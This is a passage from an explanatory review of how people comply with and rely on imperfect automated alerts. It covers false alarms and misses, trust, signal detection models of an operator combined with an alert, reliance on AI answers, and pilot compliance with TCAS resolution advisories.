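| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| False alarms only | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Misses only | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 | 1 | 0.56 |

The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect, so students whose alert gave only false alarms did not need to look for failures until it sounded.

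Misses had no measurable effect on compliance. Students with the alert that missed events responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect alert (0.41 seconds). Students with the alert that gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds on average.

False alarms did seem to weaken reliance. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. It averaged 243 with the alert that gave false alarms, 182 with the one that missed failures, and about 100 with the perfect one. (They report 131 for the perfect alert and 98 for no alert, but describe tracking as better with the alert, so they probably swapped the two figures.) The difference between the two imperfect alerts was not statistically significant, but students whose alert gave false alarms tracked clearly worse than those with the perfect alert, apparently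 because they were watching the gauge while the alert was silent.

That may have been sensible preparation. The alert sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so the students could expect to need the gauge soon. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because the students then took longer to decide. But the gauge was hard to read and half of the trials contained no failure, so slow decisions do not rule it out.

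The effect of false alarms also looks different in the students' final answers than in their tracking. When the alert was correctly silent, students agreed with it 92% of the time if it was prone to false alarms, 93% if it was perfect and 82% if it was prone to misses. False alarms reduced reliance in the sense of leaving the gauge unchecked, but hardly reduced it in the sense of accepting the alert's silence in the final answer.

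*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) had already measured attention directly, by tracking the eyes of 39 student pilots as they flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched system gauges for ten failures. The false-alarm-prone alert gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the miss-prone alert missed three failures and gave one false alarm.

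| Alert | Time spent looking at the gauges in quiet periods | Delay before first look in busy periods | Failures detected in busy periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 19 s | 92% |
| Perfect | 5.7% | 4.5 s | 100% |
| Mostly false alarms | 11.3% | 16 s | 42% |
| Mostly misses | 18.6% | 4.0 s | 58% |

Pilots with the miss-prone alert checked the gauges more often in quiet periods but were still quick to check them after an alarm, as Meyer's proposal implies. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert were slow to check the gauges after an alarm, and in quiet periods they watched them almost as much as pilots with no alert, so the alert saved them hardly any attention. However, this alert also missed one failure, so some of that watching was justified.

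In Rice (2009), participants searched aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that was 55% to 100% accurate. False alarms reduced compliance a lot and reliance a little, while misses reduced reliance a lot and compliance a little. All four effects were statistically significant.

Wiczorek and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which they held one predictive value constant and avoided perfect alerts. Sixty students saw blurred images of nine digits for two seconds each and decided whether one of the digits was a 3. Half of the images contained a 3. Two seconds before each image, a red or green cue indicated whether to expect one. Students gained ten points for a correct answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got feedback every time. In two groups of 15, the PPV was 0.9 and the NPV was either 0.75 or 0.95. In the other two, the NPV was 0.9 and the PPV was either 0.75 or 0.95.

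The NPV had no significant effect on compliance, though with only 30 people in each comparison, the experiment could have missed a small one. The PPV had a large effect on reliance, accounting for about a quarter of the variation between participants. Students relied on the green cue when the PPV was 0.95, but those given a PPV of 0.75 showed no measurable reliance and judged images after a green cue much as they did with no cue. They were neglecting a lot of information, because the green cue was equally accurate in both groups and raised the chance that there was no 3 from 50% to 90%.

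The largest of these studies, *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016), does not fit the pattern. In it, 88 participants did a simulated flight task with an alert that was right 90% or 60% of the time. Most of the alert's errors were false alarms for half of the participants and misses for the other half. False alarms affected only compliance, and misses affected only reliance, as Meyer proposed.

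| Study | Participants | Did false alarms reduce reliance? | Did misses reduce compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | 32 | Yes in tracking, no in final answers | No |
| Rice | – | Yes, slightly | Yes, slightly |
| Wiczorek and colleagues | 60 | Yes | No |
| Chancey and Handley | 88 | No | No |

Dixon and colleagues, Rice, and Chancey and Handley all found that false alarms reduced compliance and misses reduced reliance, as Meyer's proposal predicts. Wiczorek and colleagues tested only the two effects that the proposal rules out, those of false alarms on reliance and of misses on compliance. Only Rice found that misses also reduced compliance. The effect of false alarms on reliance is probably real, since it occurred even when Wiczorek and colleagues held the NPV constant, but it seems to depend on the task and on how researchers measure reliance.

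### Why false alarms might affect reliance

One possible reason is that false alarms are easier to notice. An operator who checks an alarm finds out at once that it is false, but may discover a miss much later or never. Dixon and colleagues suggest that the more obvious errors lower people's opinion of the whole device, so they stop distinguishing between its alarms and its silence. However, Wiczorek and colleagues made both kinds of error equally visible by giving feedback after every image, and false alarms still had the wider effect. The researchers suggest people may pay more attention to alarms even when the display gives both messages equal prominence.

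*Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009) provides some support for the idea of a single overall opinion. The 36 participants tracked a target while monitoring two gauges, each with its own automated aid. One aid was more reliable than the other, but participants combined their experience of both into one estimate for the whole system. If errors by one device can make people doubt another, a device's false alarms can plausibly make them doubt that same device when it is silent.

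People may also be more afraid of missing a danger than of responding needlessly. Any reason to doubt the alert would then make them more careful during silence. Wiczorek and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a fall in PPV from 0.9 to 0.7 reduced compliance by about 25%, and a much smaller fall in NPV, from 0.98 to 0.93, reduced reliance by about as much. But this comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two error rates rose by similar factors. False alarms tripled from 10% to 30% of all alarms, while misses rose three and a half times, from 2% to 7% of all silences.

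Dixon and colleagues also propose that frequent alarms disrupt the other task. This explanation fits their results less well, because they measured tracking before the alarm in each trial, at least 18 seconds after the previous one. The disruption would have had to last at least that long to affect tracking.

### How dependence on silence grows

When an alert is usually right, an operator who looks at the raw data during silence nearly always finds that all is well. These looks take time from other work, so the operator has a reason to make fewer of them. By the rule for cross-checks, a look is worthwhile only if

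1 − NPV > K / M

where K is the cost of looking and M the cost of a miss. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as the effort of a look, the operator should keep looking unless fewer than one silence in 1,000 hides a danger.

Operators will find it hard to judge from experience how rarely an alert misses a danger. If a danger was present in one of every 100 silences, an operator who checked 300 silences would still have about a 5% chance of finding no misses. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 checks.

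As operators look less often, they also learn less about the misses. Suppose one silence in 100 hides a danger and an operator checks 5% of silences at random. In 2,000 silences there will be 20 misses, and the operator's checks will catch about one. The operator hears every false alarm, but the other 19 misses may go unseen unless they cause visible harm. An alert with many misses can therefore seem more reliable than it is, which encourages the operator to look even less.

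In an eye-tracking experiment by Wickens and colleagues, pilots with a perfect alert looked at the gauges 5.7% of the time, less than half as much as pilots without one. They looked more at the image they were searching for targets, 58.7% of the time compared with 50.0%. Freeing attention in this way is the main benefit of an alert, so less monitoring isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers had told these pilots that the alert was perfect, so the experiment measured how far people reduce their monitoring when they have good reason to. It didn't measure how quickly they do so through experience, or what happens at the first miss.

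Almost none of the chemical plant participants checked green lights when one in 50 was wrong, even though they knew the alert was imperfect. In real operations, crews and control-room staff have had accidents after taking silence as proof that nothing was wrong.

The first failure needs separate study because people change their behaviour afterwards. Clegg, Vieane and Sebok examined the first error of a decision aid, a program that recommends what to do, after a long run of correct operation. They compared wrong advice, which tests for automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong), with missing advice, which tests for complacency (monitoring too little because the machine has worked so far). Earlier comparisons had not separated the effect of the error itself from the effect of how much people expected it.

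### After the first observed error

Many people expect machines to work perfectly and lose trust sharply when they see one fail. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) called this expectation the perfect automation schema. They also reported that people who knew why an aid might make errors kept more trust in it after it made them.

A sharp fall in trust is partly a reasonable response from someone who started with the wrong belief. Suppose an operator has heard ten alarms, nine of them true, and estimates the PPV at 90%. If the next alarm is false, the estimate falls to nine in 11, or about 82%. If another operator believes the device is never wrong, a single false alarm disproves that belief and leaves no estimate to replace it. Training that presents an alert as infallible can therefore make the first false alarm more damaging than training that gives an accurate figure.

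Expecting a device to always be right can be more dangerous when it is silent than when it sounds an alarm. Operators learn almost at once from the first false alarm that its alarms can be wrong, but those who no longer check the data may keep believing that it never misses anything until a miss causes harm.

### Trust as an attitude

These experiments mostly measured behaviour, but researchers often describe the results as changes in trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude that guides behaviour, especially when a system is too complex or a situation too unexpected for people to understand fully. They define trust in a system as the belief that it will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could be harmed. People base this trust on the system's performance (what it does, such as how often its alarms are true), its process (how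 it works) and its purpose (why its designers made it). A pilot who has seen an alert fail may still trust its purpose.

If false alarms reduce compliance by reducing trust, then trust mediates the effect. To test this, researchers estimate how much false alarms lower trust, and how much compliance changes with trust among people who had the same false alarm rate. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect, which is the part of the fall in compliance that happens because trust fell. If extra false alarms lower trust by two points on a scale, and each point goes with a difference of five percentage points in compliance, the indirect effect is a fall of ten percentage points.

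Chancey and Handley carried out this test with 88 participants, who rated all three bases of trust. Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the analysis favoured the conclusion that it did not mediate the effect of misses on reliance. Half of the participants worked under high risk and half under low risk. The individual bases of trust acted as mediators only in the high-risk group, where purpose linked false alarms to compliance and process linked them to reliance. False alarms may therefore affect reliance indirectly, even though the study found that they had no overall effect on it.

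In *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, the dissertation on the same experiment, Chancey (2016) reports that false alarms first changed participants' view of how the alert performed, which then shaped the other bases of trust. Chancey argues that trust affects behaviour only if people face an obvious choice and see a risk in not depending on the system. An alarm presents that choice clearly. During silence, operators may never decide whether to rely on the alert, which could explain why misses affected behaviour directly rather than through trust.

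Mediation analyses cannot prove that trust causes compliance, because researchers cannot randomly assign levels of trust. Someone who has decided to ignore an alarm may report low trust because of that decision. *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, a study of 44 people in a similar flight task, found partial mediation, but notes that several earlier experiments that accounted for whether trust or compliance came first had failed to confirm mediation. Wiczorek and Manzey found no mediation in the chemical plant task. Only a small cash bonus was at stake there, so their result may be compatible with Chancey's view that risk matters, but the studies also used different tasks and trust ratings.

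Researchers also disagree about whether people have one kind of trust or two. If a single level of trust drove both compliance and reliance, people would rely less on whichever alert they complied with less. Rice instead found that false alarms mainly reduced compliance and misses mainly reduced reliance. Rice and Hunt (2009), in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, compared four models in a similar target-detection task and concluded that only one with several processes, which they described as processes of trust, explained the results. Chancey and Handley reject the idea that compliance and reliance reflect two types of trust, because trust did not explain how misses affected reliance. Both findings can be true if there are two processes and only one depends on trust. In that case, asking operators how much they trust an alert can help predict whether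 they will respond to its alarms, but their eye movements are a better guide to whether they still check the gauges when it is silent.

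## Combining an alert with one's own judgement

Many operators have some evidence of their own when an alert sounds. A driver who hears a collision warning may be able to see the road, and an anaesthetist can look at the patient. A glance at the road or the patient can mislead, so the operator has to combine two sources that may both be wrong. In the chemical plant experiments, by contrast, the images always showed whether a product was faulty.

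### Two detectors in series

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the operator and the alert as two detectors, with cockpits, automated factories and power plant control rooms in mind. Both receive noisy data, some of it shared. The operator first receives the alert's output, then examines the data and makes the final decision.

Researchers often call the operator's own threshold a cutoff. An alarm makes danger more likely, so the operator should demand less evidence of their own and lower the cutoff. After silence, the operator should raise it. The size of both moves follows from the rule for the best β, with the base rate replaced by the chance of danger given the alert's message:

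β after an alarm = (F / M) × [(1 − p) / p] × (f / h)

β after silence = (F / M) × [(1 − p) / p] × [(1 − f) / (1 − h)]

F is the cost of a false response, M the cost of a miss, p the base rate, and h and f the alert's hit and false alarm rates. The first two factors give the best β without an alert, and the third adjusts it for the alert. If the alert is worthless, h equals f, so the third factor is 1 in both formulas and the cutoff should not change.

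The cutoff lies at ln β / dH on the scale of the operator's own evidence, where dH is the operator's d′ and zero is the midpoint between the average normal case and the average dangerous one. Meyer and Kuchar give an example in which operator and alert both have a d′ of 1, danger is present half the time, and a false response is half as bad as a miss. Without an alert, the cutoff is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The alert has a fairly low threshold, with a hit rate of 0.79 and a false alarm rate of 0.42. An alarm therefore adds ln (0.42 / 0.79), or −0.63, to the cutoff, and silence adds ln (0.58 / 0.21), or about 1.01.

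| Situation | Best cutoff | Dangerous cases the operator reports | Normal cases the operator reports as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | −0.69 | 88% | 58% |
| After an alarm | −1.32 | 97% | 79% |
| After silence | 0.31 | 57% | 21% |

*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* defines the operator's overall hit rate with the alert as an average of the rates after alarms and after silences, weighted by how often the alert sounds in danger. Here that average is 88%, the same as without the alert. The overall false alarm rate, calculated in the same way, falls from 58% to 45%, so the operator finds as many dangers with fewer needless responses. The operator and alert have a joint d′ of about 1.3.

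### How much an alert can add

Meyer and Kuchar repeated this calculation for many pairs, each time choosing the alert's threshold that gave the best joint result. A simple formula comes close to their values:

best joint d′ ≈ √(dH² + dA² − 0.3 × dH × dA)

where dA is the alert's d′. Without the last term, this is the joint sensitivity of two detectors that share their full scores. The last term is the loss that occurs because a binary alert passes on only one of two messages.

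The table applies the model to an operator with a d′ of 1. The last two columns are for a case where danger is present half the time and both mistakes are equally bad.

| Alert's d′ | Best joint d′ | Joint d′ by the formula | Correct decisions by the better member alone | Correct decisions by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 69.1% | 74.2% |
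| 2 | 2.06 | 2.10 | 84.1% | 84.8% |

Combining the alert with the operator's own judgement helps most when the two are equally good. When the alert is much better, the operator should rarely overrule it. If the alert's d′ is 2, for example, the operator should dismiss an alarm only when their own evidence falls below −1.67. That happens in about 12% of false alarms and 1.5% of true ones, so the operator corrects few errors and adds some new ones. When the alert is much worse, it should move the operator's cutoff so little that it seldom changes a decision.

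Sorkin and Woods also found that the best threshold for an alert on its own is not the best for the alert and operator together. Suppose that one case in ten is dangerous, a miss is as bad as a false alarm, and operator and alert each have a d′ of 2. The best threshold for the alert alone is strict and leads to about 70 errors in 1,000 cases, while a neutral threshold leads to about 159, most of them false alarms. But an operator who combines the alert with their own evidence in the best way can dismiss many of the extra false alarms, so the pair makes about 51 errors with the strict alert and 48 with the neutral one.

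This small gain requires much more work, because the neutral alert sounds 227 times in 1,000 cases and the strict one only 62 times. An operator who has time to examine only 100 alarms properly may do better with the strict alert. Sorkin and Woods therefore recommend considering the operator's workload when choosing the threshold.

### When the pair does worse than one member alone

All these gains depend on moving the cutoff by the right distance. An operator who never moves it performs as if there were no alert. One who moves it very far obeys the alert every time, so the pair performs only as well as the alert alone. The next table shows the joint d′ for the same operator, with a neutral alert, when the cutoff moves by different multiples of the right distance.

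| Alert's d′ | No movement | Half the right distance | The right distance | Three times the right distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.86 | 2.06 | 2.00 |

When the operator and the alert are equally good, the two together do better than either alone over a wide range of weights. If the alert is strong and the operator gives it half the weight it should have, their combined performance falls to 1.86, below the 2.00 that the alert would achieve alone. Giving a weak alert too much weight reduces performance similarly, whereas ignoring it hardly reduces performance at all.

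### What people do with good and bad alerts

Meyer and Kuchar review several experiments that measured how far people move their cutoffs. Ingleby (1974) asked participants to detect a sound with help from a visual cue. They used different cutoffs depending on the cue, but the difference was clearly smaller than it should have been, except when the cue was highly valid. Participants then seemed to listen less carefully and to follow the cue, although the sound alone was still the better evidence. Murrell (1977) had people search 16 lines for a longer one and also found that they made too little use of a cue, which helped them only when it indicated where to look.

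In two experiments by Botzer, Meyer and Parmet (2013), participants sorted intact from faulty items by their pattern of light and dark areas, with a cue to help them. The researchers varied the validity of the cue, and changed the effort needed by varying the contrast. Participants gave more weight to the more valid cue, but less than its validity justified, and they did not depend on the cue more when the images were harder to judge.

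*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) compared an alert that was better than its users, and right 90% of the time, with one that was worse than its users, and right 70% of the time. Eighty students judged from the lengths of bars in a picture whether a product was faulty. They gained ten points for each correct decision and lost ten for each wrong one. Each student did 60 trials alone, then 80 practice trials with an alert, then 200 more trials with it. Half of the students were told after each decision whether they had been right. The table's values for the best possible pair come from the two-detector model.

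| | d′ with the weak alert | d′ with the good alert |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Alert alone | 1.05 | 2.6 |
| Best possible pair | about 2.0 | about 2.8 |
| Actual pair, no feedback | 1.60 | 2.0 |
| Actual pair, with feedback | 1.61 | 2.48 |

Without feedback, students with the good alert did not do significantly better than students working alone. Feedback helped, but these students would still have done slightly better by obeying the alert every time. The weak alert made students do worse than they had on their own, with or without feedback, even though they had worked alone first and the practice should have made them better.

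Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that people underuse good alerts and overuse weak ones. Their measurements support the claim about good alerts. With the good alert, the cutoffs after an alarm and after silence should have been about 2.5 apart, but they were only 1.4 apart without feedback and 2.3 apart with it.

Overuse is a less convincing explanation for the results with the weak alert. The best distance was about 0.95, and the students averaged 0.7 without feedback and 1.1 with it. In the model, even at twice the best distance, students would have done slightly better with the alert than alone. The students probably used their own evidence less well once they had an alert, either because they looked at the bars less carefully or because their cutoffs varied from picture to picture. That would also explain why students with the good alert and feedback reached only 2.48 even though their cutoffs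 were nearly right.

According to one common theory, people follow an alert when they trust it more than they trust themselves. The students' ratings did not fit this theory, because they trusted the weak alert less than their own judgement but still used it, and those with more self-confidence did not use their alert any less. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people see the task as teamwork, and so feel that they should contribute even when the alert is better and should not completely reject its help even when it is poor. In a study of human advice that Wiczorek and Meyer cite, experts took about 20% of the advice that novices gave them, while novices took no more than 40% of the advice they were offered.

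### Too little adjustment in both directions

Later experiments measured how much of the possible gain people miss. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), participants decided whether an image contained more orange or more blue dots. A program with a d′ of 3 gave its answer first, and the participants knew it was right 93% of the time. In the experiment with purely binary answers, the program raised their hit rate from 83% to 89% and lowered their false alarm rate from 13% to 8%. Their d′ rose by 0.55, less than half the gain possible with the best use of the program. They would have done better by accepting every answer it gave.

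Participants moved their cutoffs about half as far as they should have, 1.33 instead of about 2.6. The pattern was almost the same in another experiment where participants won or lost points for each answer, so lack of motivation is unlikely to be the main cause.

Moving the cutoff too little is only one possible strategy. Bartlett and McCarley point out that someone who accepts the program's answer on some trials and ignores it on others would also appear to move the cutoff. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) compared these explanations in two experiments with uncertain numerical readings. The best explanation was that people adjust their cutoff on some trials and defer to the alert outright on others. When they defer, they discard their own evidence, which could also explain the loss of sensitivity among Wiczorek and Meyer's students.

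The accuracy of an alert affects how close people come to making the best possible use of it. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people alerts that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% alerts improved their decisions, but the 60% alert did not. People came close to the best possible use of the 60% alert, which deserved little weight, but fell far short with the other two. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, found the same with 127 participants, and also found that people fell further short when their own task was harder.

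People therefore adjust to the quality of an alert, but too little. The weight they give it stays moderate, which is too high for a worthless alert, roughly right for a weak one and much too low for an excellent one. This explains how Meyer's students could keep responding to warnings that carried no information while people in other experiments neglected good ones. Researchers have long known that people detecting signals without an alert also adjust their cutoffs too little to the base rate and the stakes, a habit Meyer and Kuchar call "sluggish beta".

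Most of these participants were students or other volunteers doing an unfamiliar task. Professionals have better evidence of their own, so an alert should add less. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified airport screeners had an average d′ of 2.31 and novices 1.32. An alert helped the novices but had no measurable effect on the screeners. The difference in benefit between the two groups narrowly missed statistical significance, so the experiment gives only modest support for the idea that alerts help professionals less.

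Face matching, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person, is closer to real work than counting dots. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues reanalysed five experiments in which people did this with a facial recognition system. On average, people with the system were less accurate than the system alone, and they combined its answers with their own very inefficiently. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* found that people who trusted such a system gained more from it, but were also more likely to accept its errors. Nearly half of the participants (46.3%) matched or beat the system, but someone can match it just by agreeing with every answer, so this figure does not show how many added anything.

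### When the operator and the alert share evidence

The two-detector calculations assume that the operator and the alert make independent errors, so the operator is no more likely to miss a dangerous case when the alert misses it too. This was true by design in the dot experiments, because the program drew its evidence at random and did not use the image. The assumption is often false at work. For example, a heart monitor and the clinician reading its screen depend on the same electrodes, so electrical interference can mislead both.

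Sorkin and Woods allowed for overlapping data from the start. Meyer and Kuchar did not, and acknowledge that their estimates of the possible gain are therefore probably too high. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, provide a way to calculate the effect. They treat evidence as a collection of cues, some of which both the person and the machine have. If the two are equally sensitive and the machine passes on its full score, then

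best joint d′ = d′ × √(2 / (1 + r))

where r is the share of cues they have in common. With no shared cues, the pair's d′ is 41% higher than that of either member. With half of the cues in common the gain is 15%, with 80% it is 5%, and with all of them it is zero. A binary alert adds even less, because it doesn't pass on its full score.

Shared evidence also changes how much weight the alert deserves. If the alert is weaker than the operator's own evidence, overlap is a reason to give it less weight, since the operator already has much of the information behind it. If the alert is stronger, the operator's own evidence is the more redundant part, which is a reason to follow the alert more closely. Overlap therefore doesn't justify neglecting very good alerts.

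An operator who doesn't notice that an alert uses some of the same evidence they do may count that evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes this error, known as correlation neglect, as mistaking agreement between two sources for independent confirmation. Suppose an operator has four equally informative readings that together give a d′ of 1, and an alert passes on a score based on two of them. The alert adds no information, but an operator who treats it as a separate source gives those two readings double weight, and the joint d′ falls to about 0.95. The loss is small in this example, but the operator also becomes more confident without good reason.

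In the model of Kong and colleagues, a more capable machine can even make such a person less accurate if they give the machine full weight and already have more than half of its cues. Some distrust then limits the error, because it reduces the weight of the evidence they have counted twice.

Kong and colleagues applied the model to data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, two language models released in 2024. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's answers only about a quarter of the weight they should have. GPT-4o alone would have scored higher than people did with its help. If people had weighted its answers correctly, their accuracy would have risen by about 2.6 percentage points. The same correction would have added almost nothing for people using Llama, the weaker model.

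A recommended answer differs from an alarm. The analysis also assumes that the AI conveyed all its evidence, so it would count any misunderstanding of the AI's explanations as distrust. The data reveal little about correlation neglect, because people and the AI shared few cues. Even so, the low weight people gave the AI is consistent with the experiments on binary alerts. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) similarly found that people with poor judgement relied too little on a much better system.

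### What a detection model leaves out

Meyer and Kuchar also assume that an alert does not change how well the operator can tell danger from normal conditions, which may not hold in practice. They report that Papastavrou and Lehto (1995) found signs that people's sensitivity differs between alarms and silence, perhaps because an alarm makes them look more carefully. Ingleby's participants, by contrast, apparently attended less to the sound when they had a very good cue. An alert can therefore raise or lower the operator's own d′, which the formula for the joint d′ treats as fixed.

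The formula also assumes that a mistake has the same consequences whether or not the alarm sounded. But an operator who misses a danger after overruling an alarm may face more blame than one who misses the same danger when no alarm sounded. It would then be reasonable for the operator to use a lower cutoff after an alarm than the formula gives, even if the employer would prefer otherwise.

Signal detection theory also divides the world into two states. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, question this division and propose formulas for states that are dangerous to some degree. In Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit display, for example, an aircraft that will pass at 2.9 miles counts as a conflict and one that will pass at 3.1 miles does not, though the danger is nearly the same. If a pilot disagrees with the alert about such a case, a binary score counts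 the disagreement as an error, although it is hardly one.

The model also leaves out the effort a decision takes. An alert can improve detection and still be a burden if it keeps interrupting other work. Meyer and Kuchar note that an alert with a low d′ may be worth having if it saves the operator from constantly watching the data. A joint d′ would not measure this benefit, which the perfect alert gave the pilots in the drone experiment by Wickens and colleagues.

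Accuracy and processing efficiency can also change separately. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people sorted shapes into two categories using cues of high or low reliability. The researchers estimated processing efficiency from response times. Valid cues helped with difficult shapes but generally did not make processing more efficient.

Finally, operators use alerts both to decide whether a particular danger is present and to maintain situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what is happening and what may happen next. Meyer and Kuchar cite research on nuclear power plants by Mumaw and colleagues (2000) as evidence that experienced operators use alerts in such complex ways. For example, a nuisance alarm may confirm that a pump has started. It would count as a false alarm in a detection test, and an engineer who removed it to improve the score could take away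 information the operator uses.

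## Aviation: alerts that demand action within seconds

Participants in the laboratory experiments lost a few seconds and a few points when they checked an alert, but an airline crew may get one at night, in the middle of a turn, with another aircraft 20 seconds away. Airlines and regulators therefore decide in advance which alerts pilots must obey at once and which they should only look into. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, issues both kinds. Its false alarms near Washington in March 2025 led to three abandoned landings.

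### From traffic advisory to resolution advisory

Large airliners carry a version called TCAS II. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a rule requiring TCAS in 1989, three years after an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, and 82 people died. The system works independently of air traffic control, as a last resort when controllers and pilots have failed to keep aircraft apart. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how it works:

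1. TCAS II sends radio signals to nearby aircraft. Their transponders, radio units that reply automatically, send back data such as altitude. From the replies, TCAS II calculates how far away each aircraft is and in what direction.
2. It estimates the time left until the closest approach, roughly by dividing the distance by the closing speed. Two aircraft that are five nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 30 seconds.
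3. If that time falls below a first threshold and the altitudes are also too close, TCAS II gives a traffic advisory. The pilots hear "Traffic, Traffic", and the other aircraft's symbol changes shape and colour on their display. Depending on altitude, this happens 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach.
4. If the time falls below a second threshold, between 15 and 35 seconds, TCAS II gives a resolution advisory. This is an instruction to climb, descend, level off or otherwise control vertical speed. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units exchange signals so that the instructions are compatible.

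TCAS II repeats the calculation every second. It can strengthen, weaken or reverse the instruction, and it announces "clear of conflict" once the aircraft are moving apart.

Traffic advisories and resolution advisories are binary alerts with their own thresholds, and they call for different actions. After a traffic advisory, pilots should look for the other aircraft as a cross-check, but they must not manoeuvre because of the advisory alone. After a resolution advisory, they must manoeuvre immediately, even if a controller has told them to do something else.

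### Why pilots must obey without checking

The main reason is time. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection and serviceability* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) gives the international standard for a pilot's response to a TCAS resolution advisory: five seconds to react, then a vertical acceleration of 0.25 g. From level flight, it takes another three seconds to reach the usual climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute. If the advisory comes 25 seconds before the closest approach, the aircraft will have moved about 460 feet up or down by then, but only about 210 feet if the pilot first spends ten seconds looking for the other aircraft.

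A pilot who looks for the traffic may also pick out the wrong aircraft. FlightGlobal reports that IFALPA, the international pilots' association, advises crews not to assume that the aircraft they can see is the one on the TCAS display. At night or near a busy airport, several may be in view.

A pilot who overrules an advisory can also undo the other crew's manoeuvre. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS instructed the airliner to climb and the cargo jet to descend. A controller, unaware of this, had told the airliner to descend. The airliner's crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

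The respond-or-ignore rule favours obeying advisories even if most of them are false. A needless manoeuvre can injure passengers or bring the aircraft closer to a third one, but a collision is far worse.

Many advisories seem needless to the crew. The NTSB describes a common case in which one aircraft climbs fast towards an altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft in level flight. The pilot of the climbing aircraft intends to level off there, but TCAS II has no data on that intention and projects that the climb will continue. It may then give the level aircraft a resolution advisory. Pilots and controllers often regard such advisories as nuisance alarms.

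### How often pilots comply

Michalski and Drozdowski of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, measured what pilots do, using radar recordings made over 12 months in the busiest part of European airspace. The recordings cover more than nine million flight hours and contain 1,256 initial resolution advisories, about one for every 7,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year gets one about every ten years, so hardly any pilot can learn from experience how often these advisories are true.

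The researchers examined the 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, since shorter ones might have ended before the pilot could respond. They could not assess 144 because the radar data lacked the vertical speed limit that the pilots saw. They scored the rest in two ways.

Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed 8 or 12 seconds after the advisory with the vertical speed the advisory required. Method B accounts for what the aircraft was doing when the advisory came. It assumes the pilot takes the standard five seconds to react and then changes vertical speed at the standard acceleration. A pilot counts as following the advisory if the change in vertical speed so far is as large as those assumptions predict, to within 300 feet per minute.

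| Response | Method A, 8 s | Method A, 12 s | Method B, 8 s | Method B, 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.9% | 55.1% | 55.0% | 53.7% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| None | – | – | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The two methods differ most in how many pilots they count as flying the opposite way. About 65% of the advisories were instructions to level off, typically while the aircraft was climbing or descending fast. A pilot who is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute and responds exactly as the standard requires will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute after eight seconds. Method A may count this as an opposite response because the aircraft is still climbing. Method B counts it as correct because the climb has slowed as much as it should have. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A counts too many opposite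 responses, but they would need recordings from the aircraft to decide which method is better.

Method B's overall figures leave out 135 level-off advisories that Method A includes at eight seconds. The omission hardly matters, since the share of correct responses at eight seconds is 54.5% in a separate breakdown in the study that includes them.

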